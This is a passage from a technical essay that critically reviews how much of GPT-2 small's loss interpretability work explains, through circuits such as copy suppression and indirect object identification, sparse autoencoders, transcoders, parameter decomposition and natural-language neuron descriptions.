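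The 76.9% score for head 10.7 may also be less impressive than it looks. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under the same kinds of ablation, although none scored as high. The researchers also refined the method repeatedly, looking for cases that resembled copy suppression but that the ablation missed, then adjusting it to include them. That is a sensible way to find out what a head does, but it fits the test to head 10.7, which may explain part of its lead over the other heads.

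### What triggers the head

The ablation leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so it shows that the head mostly attends to predicted tokens but not how it finds them. The natural hypothesis is that the residual stream at "and" contains a component along the unembedding vector of "love", and the head's query picks it up directly.

The researchers tested this by recomputing the attention to each earlier token from that component alone, without restricting the head's output. This preserved only 25% of the KL effect. They then let the query also read related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. That raised the figure to 61%, but it required about 100,000 fitted numbers, too many for a readable explanation. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head was attending to a capitalised word, which suggests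 that the restricted query misses real cases of copy suppression rather than some unrelated function.

Nobody seems to have tested the restricted query and the restricted output together. In the earlier ablation, the joint score of 76.9% was close to the product of the two separate scores (95.2% × 81.1% = 77.2%). If the same held here, an account of both what triggers the head and what it writes would explain about 20% of its effect in the simple version and 50% in the fitted one. McDougall and colleagues call the query their main limitation. They had long believed, mistakenly, that the unembedding was the main input, which they attribute to having run only experiments that made it look that way.

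### The head's share of the whole model

Removing head 10.7's direct path to the output raises GPT-2 small's loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102 nats, according to a chart in *Copy Suppression*. The head's indirect effect through later layers accounts for another 0.0016 nats. Dividing these figures by the model's 7.7-nat improvement over a uniform guess, or by its 2.2-nat improvement over a predictor that sees only the current token, roughly gives the head's share of the whole model's performance.

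| | Loss (nats) | Share of the 7.7 nats | Share of the 2.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of head 10.7 | 0.0102 | 0.13% | 0.46% |
| Part explained by copy suppression (82%) | 0.0084 | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| The same, if the direct effect were 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.53% | 1.9% |

The last row comes from a footnote in the same paper, which puts the direct effects of this head and nine other heads in layer 10 above 0.05 nats each. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The smaller figure is better supported, because the chart's loss axis spans only 0.014 nats and could not show a rise of 0.05. On either figure, a thorough study of one head accounts for less than 2% of what the model gains from reading context.

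Deleting head 10.7 entirely may also have a smaller effect than the effects of its two paths added together. GPT-2 small has another copy-suppressing head, 11.10, in the last layer. If head 10.7 stops lowering the score of "love", the word is still strongly predicted at the last layer, so head 11.10 suppresses it more.

### The 26 heads that choose between Mary and John

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small covers the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit's 26 heads were enough by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with averages and leaving the MLPs intact. They averaged over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, so the replaced outputs still carried information common to all sentences of that template, such as the expectation of a name at the end.

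Their measure was the logit difference, meaning the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 in the full model and about 3.10 in the circuit, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%. In terms of loss, the circuit does better than that. If the only question is which of the two names comes next, a logit difference of $d$ gives a loss of

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-d}\right)$$

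which is 0.69 nats for an even guess ($d = 0$), 0.044 for the circuit and 0.028 for the model. The circuit therefore recovers about 98% of the gap. This calculation is approximate because it uses average logit differences, and sentences with small differences would raise all the losses. But it does show that 87% of a logit difference is not 87% of a loss, even on the sentences where both were measured.

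A circuit can also score high without being the right one. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive 13-head version that leaves out, among others, the heads that lower the right name's score and those that step in only when other heads are removed. The naive circuit comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit is off by 0.46. The researchers then removed the same heads from each circuit and from the full model and compared the results. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit matched the model much more closely than the naive one did. When they searched for the sets that would cause the largest mismatch, both circuits did badly, and the 26-head circuit differed from the model by as much as 3.09, nearly the full model's original logit difference.

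### Months, numerals and number ranges

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt lists people born in February, March and April, then asks for the month of a fourth person. To find the circuit, they ablated heads and MLPs one at a time, discarding each one if the logit difference between the correct next item and the last item given stayed above 80% of its original value. They swept back and forth through the layers until they could remove no more components. They chose the 80% threshold themselves, and a higher one would have produced a larger circuit.

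The three circuits share several heads. Lan and colleagues propose that heads 1.5 and 4.4 recognise members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, head 9.1 attends mainly to the most recent member, and the MLP in layer 9 computes the next one. The evidence for these roles varies. In a text with months in order and numerals scrambled, head 4.4 attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, which suggests that it responds to order. Removing the layer 9 MLP cut performance by more than 90% on all three tasks, which shows that it is important but not how it gets from April to May.

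Removing the five most important heads from the finished numerals circuit, one at a time, gives drops of 44%, 33%, 42%, 35% and 28%, which add up to 182%. Each drop is larger than it would be in the full model because the pruning had already discarded any part that could have substituted for the removed head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported even higher figures for a few heads on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-". A hypothesis that included 2 of the model's 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and one that included 8 recovered 98.0%. These scores come from swapping between such prompts, and the model still predicts some number after a swap, so the 98.0% covers only which number it predicts.

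### What the narrow circuits are worth on web text

As with induction, a circuit reduces average loss by the share of tokens where it applies times the reduction on each of those tokens. Nobody appears to have counted how often the Mary-and-John construction, sequences of months or number ranges occur in web text. But we can calculate how common they would have to be for their circuits to match head 10.7's direct effect of about 0.01 nats.

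A circuit could reduce the loss at one token by at most roughly the loss from guessing evenly among the candidates. That is ln 2 for two names, ln 12 for sequences limited to 12 members, and ln 101 for numbers from 0 to 100.

| Task | Largest saving per token (nats) | Frequency needed to save 0.01 nats on average |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 0.69 | one token in 69 |
| Continuing a sequence of up to 12 members | 2.48 | one token in 248 |
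| Completing a number range | 4.62 | one token in about 460 |

To match one copy-suppressing head, the circuit would need ten Mary-and-John sentences in a 700-token news article, each ending in a choice between exactly two names. The sentences these circuits handle are surely far rarer in real text, so each circuit probably accounts for well under 0.1% of GPT-2 small's improvement over a uniform guess.

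Ordinary text also breaks the conditions the circuits depend on. The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe discards any name that occurs twice, but in a real story both names usually recur. They tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. As a control, they added a sentence that mentioned John again instead, and the model did slightly better than on the original sentences. Their analysis doesn't cover how the heads behave when both names repeat, so the 87% figure doesn't apply to such passages.

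The heads may do more than the explanations behind these estimates describe. Head 10.7 first drew attention as a "Negative Name Mover Head" in the Mary-and-John circuit, because it lowered the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads might hedge against mistakes that would cause high loss. Other researchers had found heads that do the opposite of induction on repeated random tokens, lowering the score of the token that followed last time. *Copy Suppression* found that across GPT-2 small and several other models, heads that did one of these things strongly also tended to do the other. The researchers conclude that both are cases of one general behaviour. Studying head 10.7 only on sentences about Mary and John would suggest that it deals with names, but it lowers the scores of all sorts of repeated tokens.

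A circuit's heads can contribute much more to predicting web text than the circuit's task does, because the heads also do other jobs. Removing them and measuring the loss on general text would capture the effect of all their jobs together, most of which nobody has described.

### When the model repairs itself

Self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for a removed earlier part, also makes it hard to assign shares. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. By the two-name formula, removing them increases loss by about 0.005 nats.

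At least two mechanisms are responsible. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying. Four of them resemble Name Mover Heads even before the removal, two normally attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Meanwhile, the copy-suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress, because the name they were lowering is no longer strongly predicted. *Copy Suppression* measured each later part's share of the repair from its contribution to the logit difference before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$):

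$$\text{share of self-repair} = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two copy-suppressing heads account for 39% of the repair. The researchers confirmed that these heads depend on the Name Mover Heads by feeding them the Name Movers' output from sentences with unrelated names. The copy-suppressing heads then attended almost equally to the right and wrong names, instead of favouring the right one as before.

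The backup heads are harder to explain. They attend less to a name when the Name Mover Heads are already predicting it, so they copy it more when the Name Movers are removed. But removing the name's unembedding direction from the signal that reaches the backup heads barely changes their behaviour, so they must respond to something else, which the researchers haven't identified. It is also unclear why self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for earlier ones, develops at all. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But copy suppression also occurs in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason for self-repair.

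Self-repair distorts estimates of a component's share in both directions. Removing a component from the full model understates its normal contribution because other components take over. Removing it from a pruned circuit, as Lan and colleagues did, can overstate its importance because the components that would have taken over are missing. Searches for components that help with a task also tend to miss those that oppose the answer, even though the opposing components can lower the model's overall loss on web text.

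A part may also be dispensable on one task for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The backup heads replace the Name Movers in sentences with only two names to copy, which is little evidence about whether they could do the same in ordinary prose.

### When three heads are enough

Researchers have found circuits of 26, 13 and 3 heads for the same sentences about Mary and John, depending on the test they used. He et al. found the 3-head circuit. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, so the correct next word is "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the final token with those heads' outputs on the second prompt. They counted the swap as successful if the model then gave the second prompt's answer a higher probability than the first's.

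The threshold was a success rate above 90% on 2,048 pairs of prompts, built from 12 templates and 149 names. In GPT-2 small, no single attention head or pair of heads reached this rate, but one set of three did. Because the search was exhaustive, the result is exact for those prompts.

A search that picks the best of many candidate sets is likely to pick one that scored well partly by luck. He et al. simulated the usual practice of scoring all candidates on a batch of prompts and reporting whether any passes the threshold. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure still reported a passing set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. They therefore propose a sequential test that keeps drawing prompts until the evidence is strong enough, with a fixed limit on the risk of a false claim.

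This result shows that the outputs of three heads at the final token carry enough information to determine which name the model ranks higher, but not that three heads can do the task alone. The other 141 heads and all 12 MLPs still run, and some of them must process the names, detect the repetition and pass the result to the three heads. If those parts were ablated, as in the test of the 26-head circuit, the three heads would have nothing useful to copy.

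The success rate can't be turned into a loss either. A swap counts as a success if the second prompt's name gets the higher logit by any margin, so a swap that left "Mary" at 1.1% and "John" at 1% would count. The loss on "Mary" would then be 4.5 nats, compared with about 0.7 for the intact model.

The number of heads needed also depends on the model's training history. The five models trained from other random seeds needed only two heads, and in each of them exactly one pair worked. With the threshold raised to 95%, the number needed in one of these models went from two to three and back over the second half of training, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A small change in the best pair's success rate was enough to cross the threshold.

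## How much of the loss survives when learned, more readable parts replace the model's own?

The circuits for names, months and number ranges each apply to one kind of sentence, but another approach covers every token. Researchers train a second network to replace one of the model's layers, or to reconstruct the activations passing through it, using a sum of features that people can read more easily than neurons. They then run GPT-2 small with the substitute in place and measure how much its loss rises. The rise is small with one substitute but grows when many are used together. In the few experiments that replace the learned features with written descriptions, the loss rises far more.

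### Splicing in a sparse autoencoder

GPT-2 small's neurons are hard to read because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts. From an activation vector $x$ of 768 numbers it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The training objective favours a close reconstruction and penalises large latents, so only a few dozen of many thousands are active on a typical token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, enforce sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest latents and setting the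 rest to zero.

To measure the loss, researchers run GPT-2 small up to the chosen point and replace the activation $x$ at every token with the SAE's output $\hat{x}$. They then run the remaining layers as usual and compare the next-token loss with the intact model's.

SAEs can reconstruct the residual stream or the output of an attention layer. In both cases, the model's own parts still compute the activations that the SAE reconstructs. An attention SAE, for instance, makes a layer's output more readable, but the original weights still determine where each head attends. A transcoder goes further by predicting an MLP's output from its input, so the MLP no longer has to run.

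### The loss at each layer

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained all three kinds of substitute for every layer of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 latents and was trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, taken from the first 256 tokens of each document. The table gives the loss recovered with one substitute in use at a time, with the resulting loss in nats in brackets. The baseline is the loss with the same activation ablated, though the definition doesn't specify how.

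| Layer | Attention output (SAE) | MLP (transcoder) | Residual stream entering the layer (SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% (3.233) | 99.7% (3.192) | 99.9% (3.191) |
| 1 | 97.2% (3.214) | 86.4% (3.182) | 99.6% (3.194) |
| 2 | 94.3% (3.215) | 81.2% (3.185) | 99.0% (3.227) |
| 3 | 87.0% (3.217) | 83.4% (3.187) | 99.0% (3.287) |
| 4 | 90.0% (3.217) | 80.1% (3.189) | 99.3% (3.278) |
| 5 | 97.8% (3.215) | 84.2% (3.188) | 99.1% (3.295) |
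| 6 | 94.3% (3.216) | 82.9% (3.191) | 98.9% (3.290) |
| 7 | 91.3% (3.218) | 81.9% (3.191) | 98.9% (3.294) |
| 8 | 88.7% (3.217) | 83.3% (3.191) | 98.6% (3.295) |
| 9 | 89.6% (3.219) | 81.9% (3.193) | 99.2% (3.294) |
| 10 | 87.7% (3.220) | 81.6% (3.199) | 98.6% (3.298) |
| 11 | 85.5% (3.242) | 77.3% (3.217) | 97.9% (3.321) |

The percentages and the losses rank the substitutes in opposite orders. At layer 8, the residual-stream SAE recovers 98.6% and the transcoder only 83.3%, but the model with the SAE is about 0.1 nats worse. Ablating the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any substitute looks good by comparison. Ablating one MLP costs the model much less. If the intact model's loss was about 3.18 or 3.19, the baseline for the layer 8 SAE works out at 10 to 11 nats, close to a uniform guess. (The attention losses cluster just above 3.21 and the transcoder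 losses just above 3.18. Ge and colleagues may have scored them on different samples of text, so small differences between columns mean little.)

Zero ablation can produce a baseline far worse than a uniform guess. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small's loss on OpenWebText is 3.12, and 132.27 with the first MLP set to zero. Against that baseline, a uniform guess would recover 94% of the loss, and a substitute that recovered 99% would still leave the model 1.3 nats worse, more than twice the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Ge and colleagues must have used a milder ablation for this MLP, because their score of 99.7% against a baseline of 132 nats would put the intact model's loss near 2.7.

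Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover more of the loss, with diminishing returns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs of eight sizes on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small. The smallest, with 768 latents, recovered 91.5% and 87.6% of the loss under two baselines, zero and mean ablation (presumably in that order). The largest, with 98,304, recovered 98.0% and 97.0%. Making the SAE 128 times as large cut the unexplained share by a factor of about four, but the last fourfold increase in size cut it only from 2.5% to 2.0% under the first baseline. Gao and colleagues found something similar for reconstruction error. Their formulas fitted much better with a term for error that remains however large the autoencoder gets. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise that no autoencoder of reasonable size could capture.

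The increase in loss can be measured in nats without a baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one SAE raised the loss of GPT-2 (it doesn't say which size) by 0.081 nats, from 3.958. Letting the activations' largest principal component bypass the SAE reduced the increase to 0.074. In the same test, the loss rose by 0.089 nats for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B.

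The starting loss of 3.958 is high partly because each test sequence had only about 69 tokens to predict. Short texts are common in this research. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens of context, and the SAEs of eight sizes were trained on at most 128. GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the substitutes preserve the model's use of text from hundreds of tokens back.

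### Why the errors cost more than their size suggests

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced GPT-2 small's activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. At every layer, the reconstructions raised the loss and the KL divergence roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee ruled out SAEs' tendency to make latents too small as the cause.

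The excess damage could mean that SAEs systematically drop information the model uses, or that the random comparison is too gentle. Activations vary much more along some of the 768 directions than others, and later layers respond mostly to the directions that vary. A random error spreads over all of them, so much of it has no effect. Commenters on Gurnee's post raised this objection, and one who tried a different kind of random error on GPT-2 small's first attention layer found that it did very large damage. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024), two follow-up studies by Heimersheim and co-authors found that the effect disappears with a different random baseline. Gurnee did measure excess damage, but much of it may come from the directions in which SAE errors point, which any realistic error would share.

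The size of the reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how much the loss rises. In Ge and colleagues' results, the layer 4 transcoder captures 73% of the variance in the MLP's output and raises the loss by perhaps 0.01 nats, while the SAE on the residual stream entering layer 8 captures 88% of that stream's variance and raises the loss by about 0.1 nats.

### Replacing every layer at once

Each loss in the table above comes from a model with one substitute and every other part intact. Errors from several substitutes can add up or do worse. For small errors, the average rise in loss is roughly quadratic in the error $e$, with some matrix $H$ that describes how sensitive the later computation is in each direction. For two substitutes,

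$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12 (e_1 + e_2)^\top H (e_1 + e_2) = \tfrac12 e_1^\top H e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2^\top H e_2 + e_1^\top H e_2$$

If the errors are unrelated, the last term averages out and the increases in loss add. If the errors line up, perhaps because every substitute misses the same rare kind of information, the last term is positive, and twelve equal errors raise the loss 144 times as much as one does, instead of 12 times.

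If the intact model's loss was 3.18, the separate increases in loss from the twelve transcoders in the table add up to about 0.14 nats, but the same formula would give about 1.6 if their errors lined up perfectly. Both figures are illustrations, because the formula holds only for small errors. The true starting loss could also be slightly lower than 3.18, which would raise both figures.

The real increase in loss is larger for two further reasons. Ge and colleagues trained each transcoder on activations from the intact model, so with eleven others in place it would receive inputs unlike any it had seen. Self-repair may also make single substitutions look less damaging than they are.

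Nobody appears to have published GPT-2 small's loss with every layer replaced. Ge and colleagues replace all the MLPs when they trace circuits, but they report loss only for replacing one MLP at a time. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) rewrote one MLP in Pythia 160M, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 small, because they expected that rewriting all of them would make the model unusable. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced all the MLPs in a four-layer language model with transcoders, but they plotted the losses without giving the numbers.

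### The same losses as training compute

Replacements look much worse on the compute-equivalent scale, which converts a loss into the amount of training compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. Gao and colleagues, who proposed the scale for judging autoencoders, put an SAE with 16 million latents into one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

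Paulo and Belrose compared the loss after each replacement with the losses of Pythia 160M's saved checkpoints. Replacing the sixth layer's MLP with a single transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Inserting a single SAE into the residual stream at the same layer raised it close to that of a checkpoint trained on 10%.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much training compute a rise in GPT-2 small's loss is equivalent to, and any estimate depends heavily on the reference curve. Inserting a residual-stream SAE in one of the later layers raises the loss by about 0.1 nats. On the curve drawn from the four GPT-2 models, that puts GPT-2 small level with a model trained with roughly 70% of its compute. The same rise can be equivalent to a much larger cut in compute on a model's own training curve, because loss usually falls very slowly late in training.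 In Goodfire's small model, whose weights the same researchers decomposed, a rise of 0.13 nats brings performance down to the level reached with 27% of the training compute. If GPT-2 small's training curve had a similar shape, inserting a single SAE would return it to its performance about a third of the way through training.

### Taking the weights themselves apart

An SAE always leaves an error, and its latents are not parts of the original model. Parameter decomposition avoids both problems by splitting the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

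$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

In stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the model is unchanged when all the subcomponents are switched on. A helper network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, and adjusts the subcomponents and estimates until the model's output stays nearly the same. Removing all or part of a subcomponent with importance 0 should therefore have little effect on the output.

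*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active, which the paper describes as a 99% reduction in size. Three in the first MLP were specific to one athlete's name, and suppressing them in the original model sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport.

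Christensen and Smith do not report the decomposed model's loss on web text, and the decomposition could not be expected to preserve it, since it only had to reproduce two sentences. For the same reason, the method may produce a computation that GPT-2 small doesn't use, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" straight to the output. To discourage this, they scored versions in which only some of the layers were decomposed, so that no layer could rely on a shortcut in another.

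In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a small Goodfire language model, but not its embedding table. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on part of the Pile. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Their method extends SPD by training with both random settings for the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter and adversarial settings chosen to damage the output as much as possible.

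| What runs in the four-layer model | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents partly on, at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the whole model, with a small remainder left out. The bottom two rows test whether a few pieces per token are enough. With a uniform guess as the baseline, those two versions recover 97% and 96% of the loss. Braun and colleagues compare their compute figures favourably with the 10% for GPT-4 because they replaced a whole model, while Gao and colleagues replaced one layer. The comparison is weak because the models differ so much in size.

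The decomposition did worse against stronger adversaries. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful settings, and 25 after 160 steps. Braun and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every attack, but one of their examples shows why the test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise it to 0.895, so they recover more than 100% of the loss on this token. When the adversary sets the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six leave out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. A graph of 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443 under attack, but the researchers didn't try to understand all of it.

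### A sparse substitute is not an explanation

All the losses so far come from substitutes that are themselves learned networks. One of Ge and colleagues' transcoders has about 38 million weights before pruning, eight times as many as the MLP it replaces. It may be easier to study, since fewer than a hundred latents are active on an average token. But matching the MLP's loss would not by itself mean that we understand the MLP. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by reserving a separate latent for each, yet have no useful structure.

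A latent becomes part of a known mechanism when someone states what activates it and what it does, and tests the statement. Ge and colleagues did some of this for GPT-2 small. In a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice, they studied a latent that helps predict "M" after the second "Web". They traced 35% of its activation to one latent for the earlier "M" and another 33% to seven more. They also found that GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences through the same heads but different latents, depending on which name comes first. If Mary is second, the model identifies her as the name after "and". If she is first, it uses a latent for people who are likely to be the main topic. The 26-head circuit doesn't include this distinction, but the evidence for it is a close reading of two example sentences.

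Readable latents aren't enough either. A common automated interpretability metric for SAEs has a language model describe each latent, then measures how well the description predicts where the latent activates. If the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is right, a latent can have a clear description even in a model that has learned nothing.

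### Written descriptions in place of activations

A stricter test discards the learned encoder and sets the latents or neurons from their descriptions alone. The first large attempt, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Another model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains. In the strictest test, the researchers put the predicted activations into GPT-2 XL and measured the change in its output probabilities, not the rise in its loss. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the highest-rated descriptions and found high error rates and little or no causal effect.

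Gao and colleagues ran a loss-based version on GPT-2 small. They described each latent of a layer 8 SAE by a set of token patterns. For a text that activates the latent, they looked for the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, then checked which of its tokens could be replaced by any other. These patterns resemble Nguyen's n-gram rules, including his wildcards, but they predict a latent instead of the next token. They then set the latents from the patterns, decoded them into the residual stream, and ran the last three layers.

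The resulting loss was lower than from explaining bigrams alone, and it improved with more latents in the dictionary and fewer active at once. Gao and colleagues chart the losses but give no percentage. This may be the broadest test of readable descriptions in GPT-2 small, because everything the first nine layers compute has to pass through the patterns. The last three layers keep their original weights, so the experiment doesn't explain them.

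The patterns vary in quality. One predicted its latent's activations with 97% precision and found 56% of them, while another had 6% precision and found 5%. Precision is also easy to overlook when scoring descriptions. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers all of these activations and scores highly under OpenAI's earlier method, although it wrongly predicts activation on every other use of the word.

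Paulo and Belrose predicted latent activations from English sentences instead of patterns. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, and used a language model to write a one-sentence description of each latent. They then used Llama 3 8B to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each latent should activate, given its description and the text. The researchers rescaled these ratings so that each latent was active about as often as it really is, kept the 32 largest, and ran the rest of the model on the result.

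With every latent set this way, Pythia 160M's loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on only 10 to 15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero did about as badly. When only some latents were replaced, descriptions chosen at random did more harm than deleting the same latents. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. The rewritten model did beat the zero baseline when the rescaling used the latents' true activation frequencies on the test texts. Paulo and Belrose expect that more data for the rescaling would bring the normal procedure closer to that result, but each run on 10,000 prompts already needed 327 million predictions.

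They attribute the failure mainly to descriptions that are too broad. Even if Llama were right about 99% of the inactive latents, it would wrongly switch on about 330 per token, ten times the number that should be active. It was right about only 80%, so it wrongly switched on more than 6,500 per token. Rescaling removes most of these errors but also switches off many latents that should be active.

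A newer method describes a whole activation instead of one latent at a time. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The descriptions are informative but include false claims about the input, at a rate that doesn't fall with more training. The score is the share of the activation's variance that the reconstruction explains, which doesn't determine how much of the loss would survive, as the transcoders and SAEs in GPT-2 small show.

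## Which predictions does no known mechanism cover?

Bigram statistics, copying and copy suppression explain part of GPT-2 small's behavior on web text, and written descriptions of its learned features don't come close to explaining the rest. One way to find what remains unexplained is to check which tokens in a passage a known mechanism could predict.

### Thirty-six predictions in a short passage

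The passage below is invented, and the marking is an illustrative judgement, not a measurement. For simplicity, every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, except the surname, which splits into "Ok", "af" and "or".

> Lena Okafor runs a bakery in Reykjavik, the capital of Iceland. The loaves that she sells to the hotel are dark. Okafor learned to bake them from her grandmother.

The model predicts 36 tokens after "Lena". A mechanism counts as covering a token if the token would be among the mechanism's more likely predictions, which is a lenient criterion.

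| What could supply the token | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A bigram table | "a", "in", the comma, "the" after the comma, "of", the full stop after "Iceland", "The", "to" after "sells", "the" after "to", "to" after "learned", "her", the last full stop | 12 |
| A longer n-gram | "or" in the first "Okafor", "capital", "that", the full stop after "dark" | 4 |
| Copying from earlier in the passage | all three pieces of the second "Okafor" | 3 |
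| Something else | "Iceland", "loaves", "she", "sells", "are", "bake", "them", "from", "grandmother" | 9 |
| Very little | the first "Ok" and "af", "runs", "bakery", "Reykjavik", "hotel", "dark", "learned" | 8 |

Induction predicts "af" and "or" after the second "Ok", but not "Ok" itself. "The" followed the earlier full stop, so induction would predict "The" again after the second one. Predicting "Ok" takes parroting, the cruder tendency to repeat words that have already appeared. The eight tokens in the last row are mostly the writer's free choices, which no model could predict well.

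The nine tokens in the "something else" row have little in common. "Loaves", "sells" and "bake" fit the topic of "bakery". "Are" agrees with "loaves", seven tokens back, although the nearest noun is "hotel". "From" goes with "learned", four tokens back. "She" depends on Lena probably being a woman, and "them" on the loaves being plural. "Iceland" depends on a fact about Reykjavik. "Grandmother" is partly a matter of style, since a less formal writer would have written "grandma".

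Some of these labels are debatable because we can't tell from the text alone whether the model recalls a phrase or a fact. The phrase "Reykjavik, the capital of Iceland" probably occurs many times in web text, so a table with five tokens of context could also predict "Iceland". In Nguyen's comparison, this would probably count as a prediction that an n-gram rule describes.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use fixed rules rather than judgement to sort tokens into six categories: word starts, word parts, word ends, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. A repeated pair of tokens counts as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general, which excludes pairs that a bigram table would predict anyway. No category covers topic, facts or agreement, so "are" would be classed as a word start, like most other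 words.

Researchers have partly traced how other models make a verb agree with its subject, as "are" does with "loaves". In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find the latents that influence the choice between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The girls that the teacher sees". In Pythia-70M, which is smaller than GPT-2 small, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the intervening clause ends, and others promote the matching verb form. About 100 parts recovered most of the model's preference for the right verb, relative to a baseline with every part set to its average.

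That result is weaker than it sounds because the test left the earliest third of the circuit intact, and some of the 100 parts are unexplained autoencoder reconstruction errors. The circuit that the researchers interpreted piece by piece has 86 parts and recovers 21%.

### Skills in order of use

If every kind of prediction needed a study like that one, the amount of work would depend on how many kinds there are and how often each is useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an answer. They assume that what a model knows consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law. The $k$-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens

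$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token needs exactly one skill, and having that skill lowers its loss from $b$ to $a$. Then a model with the first $n$ skills has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

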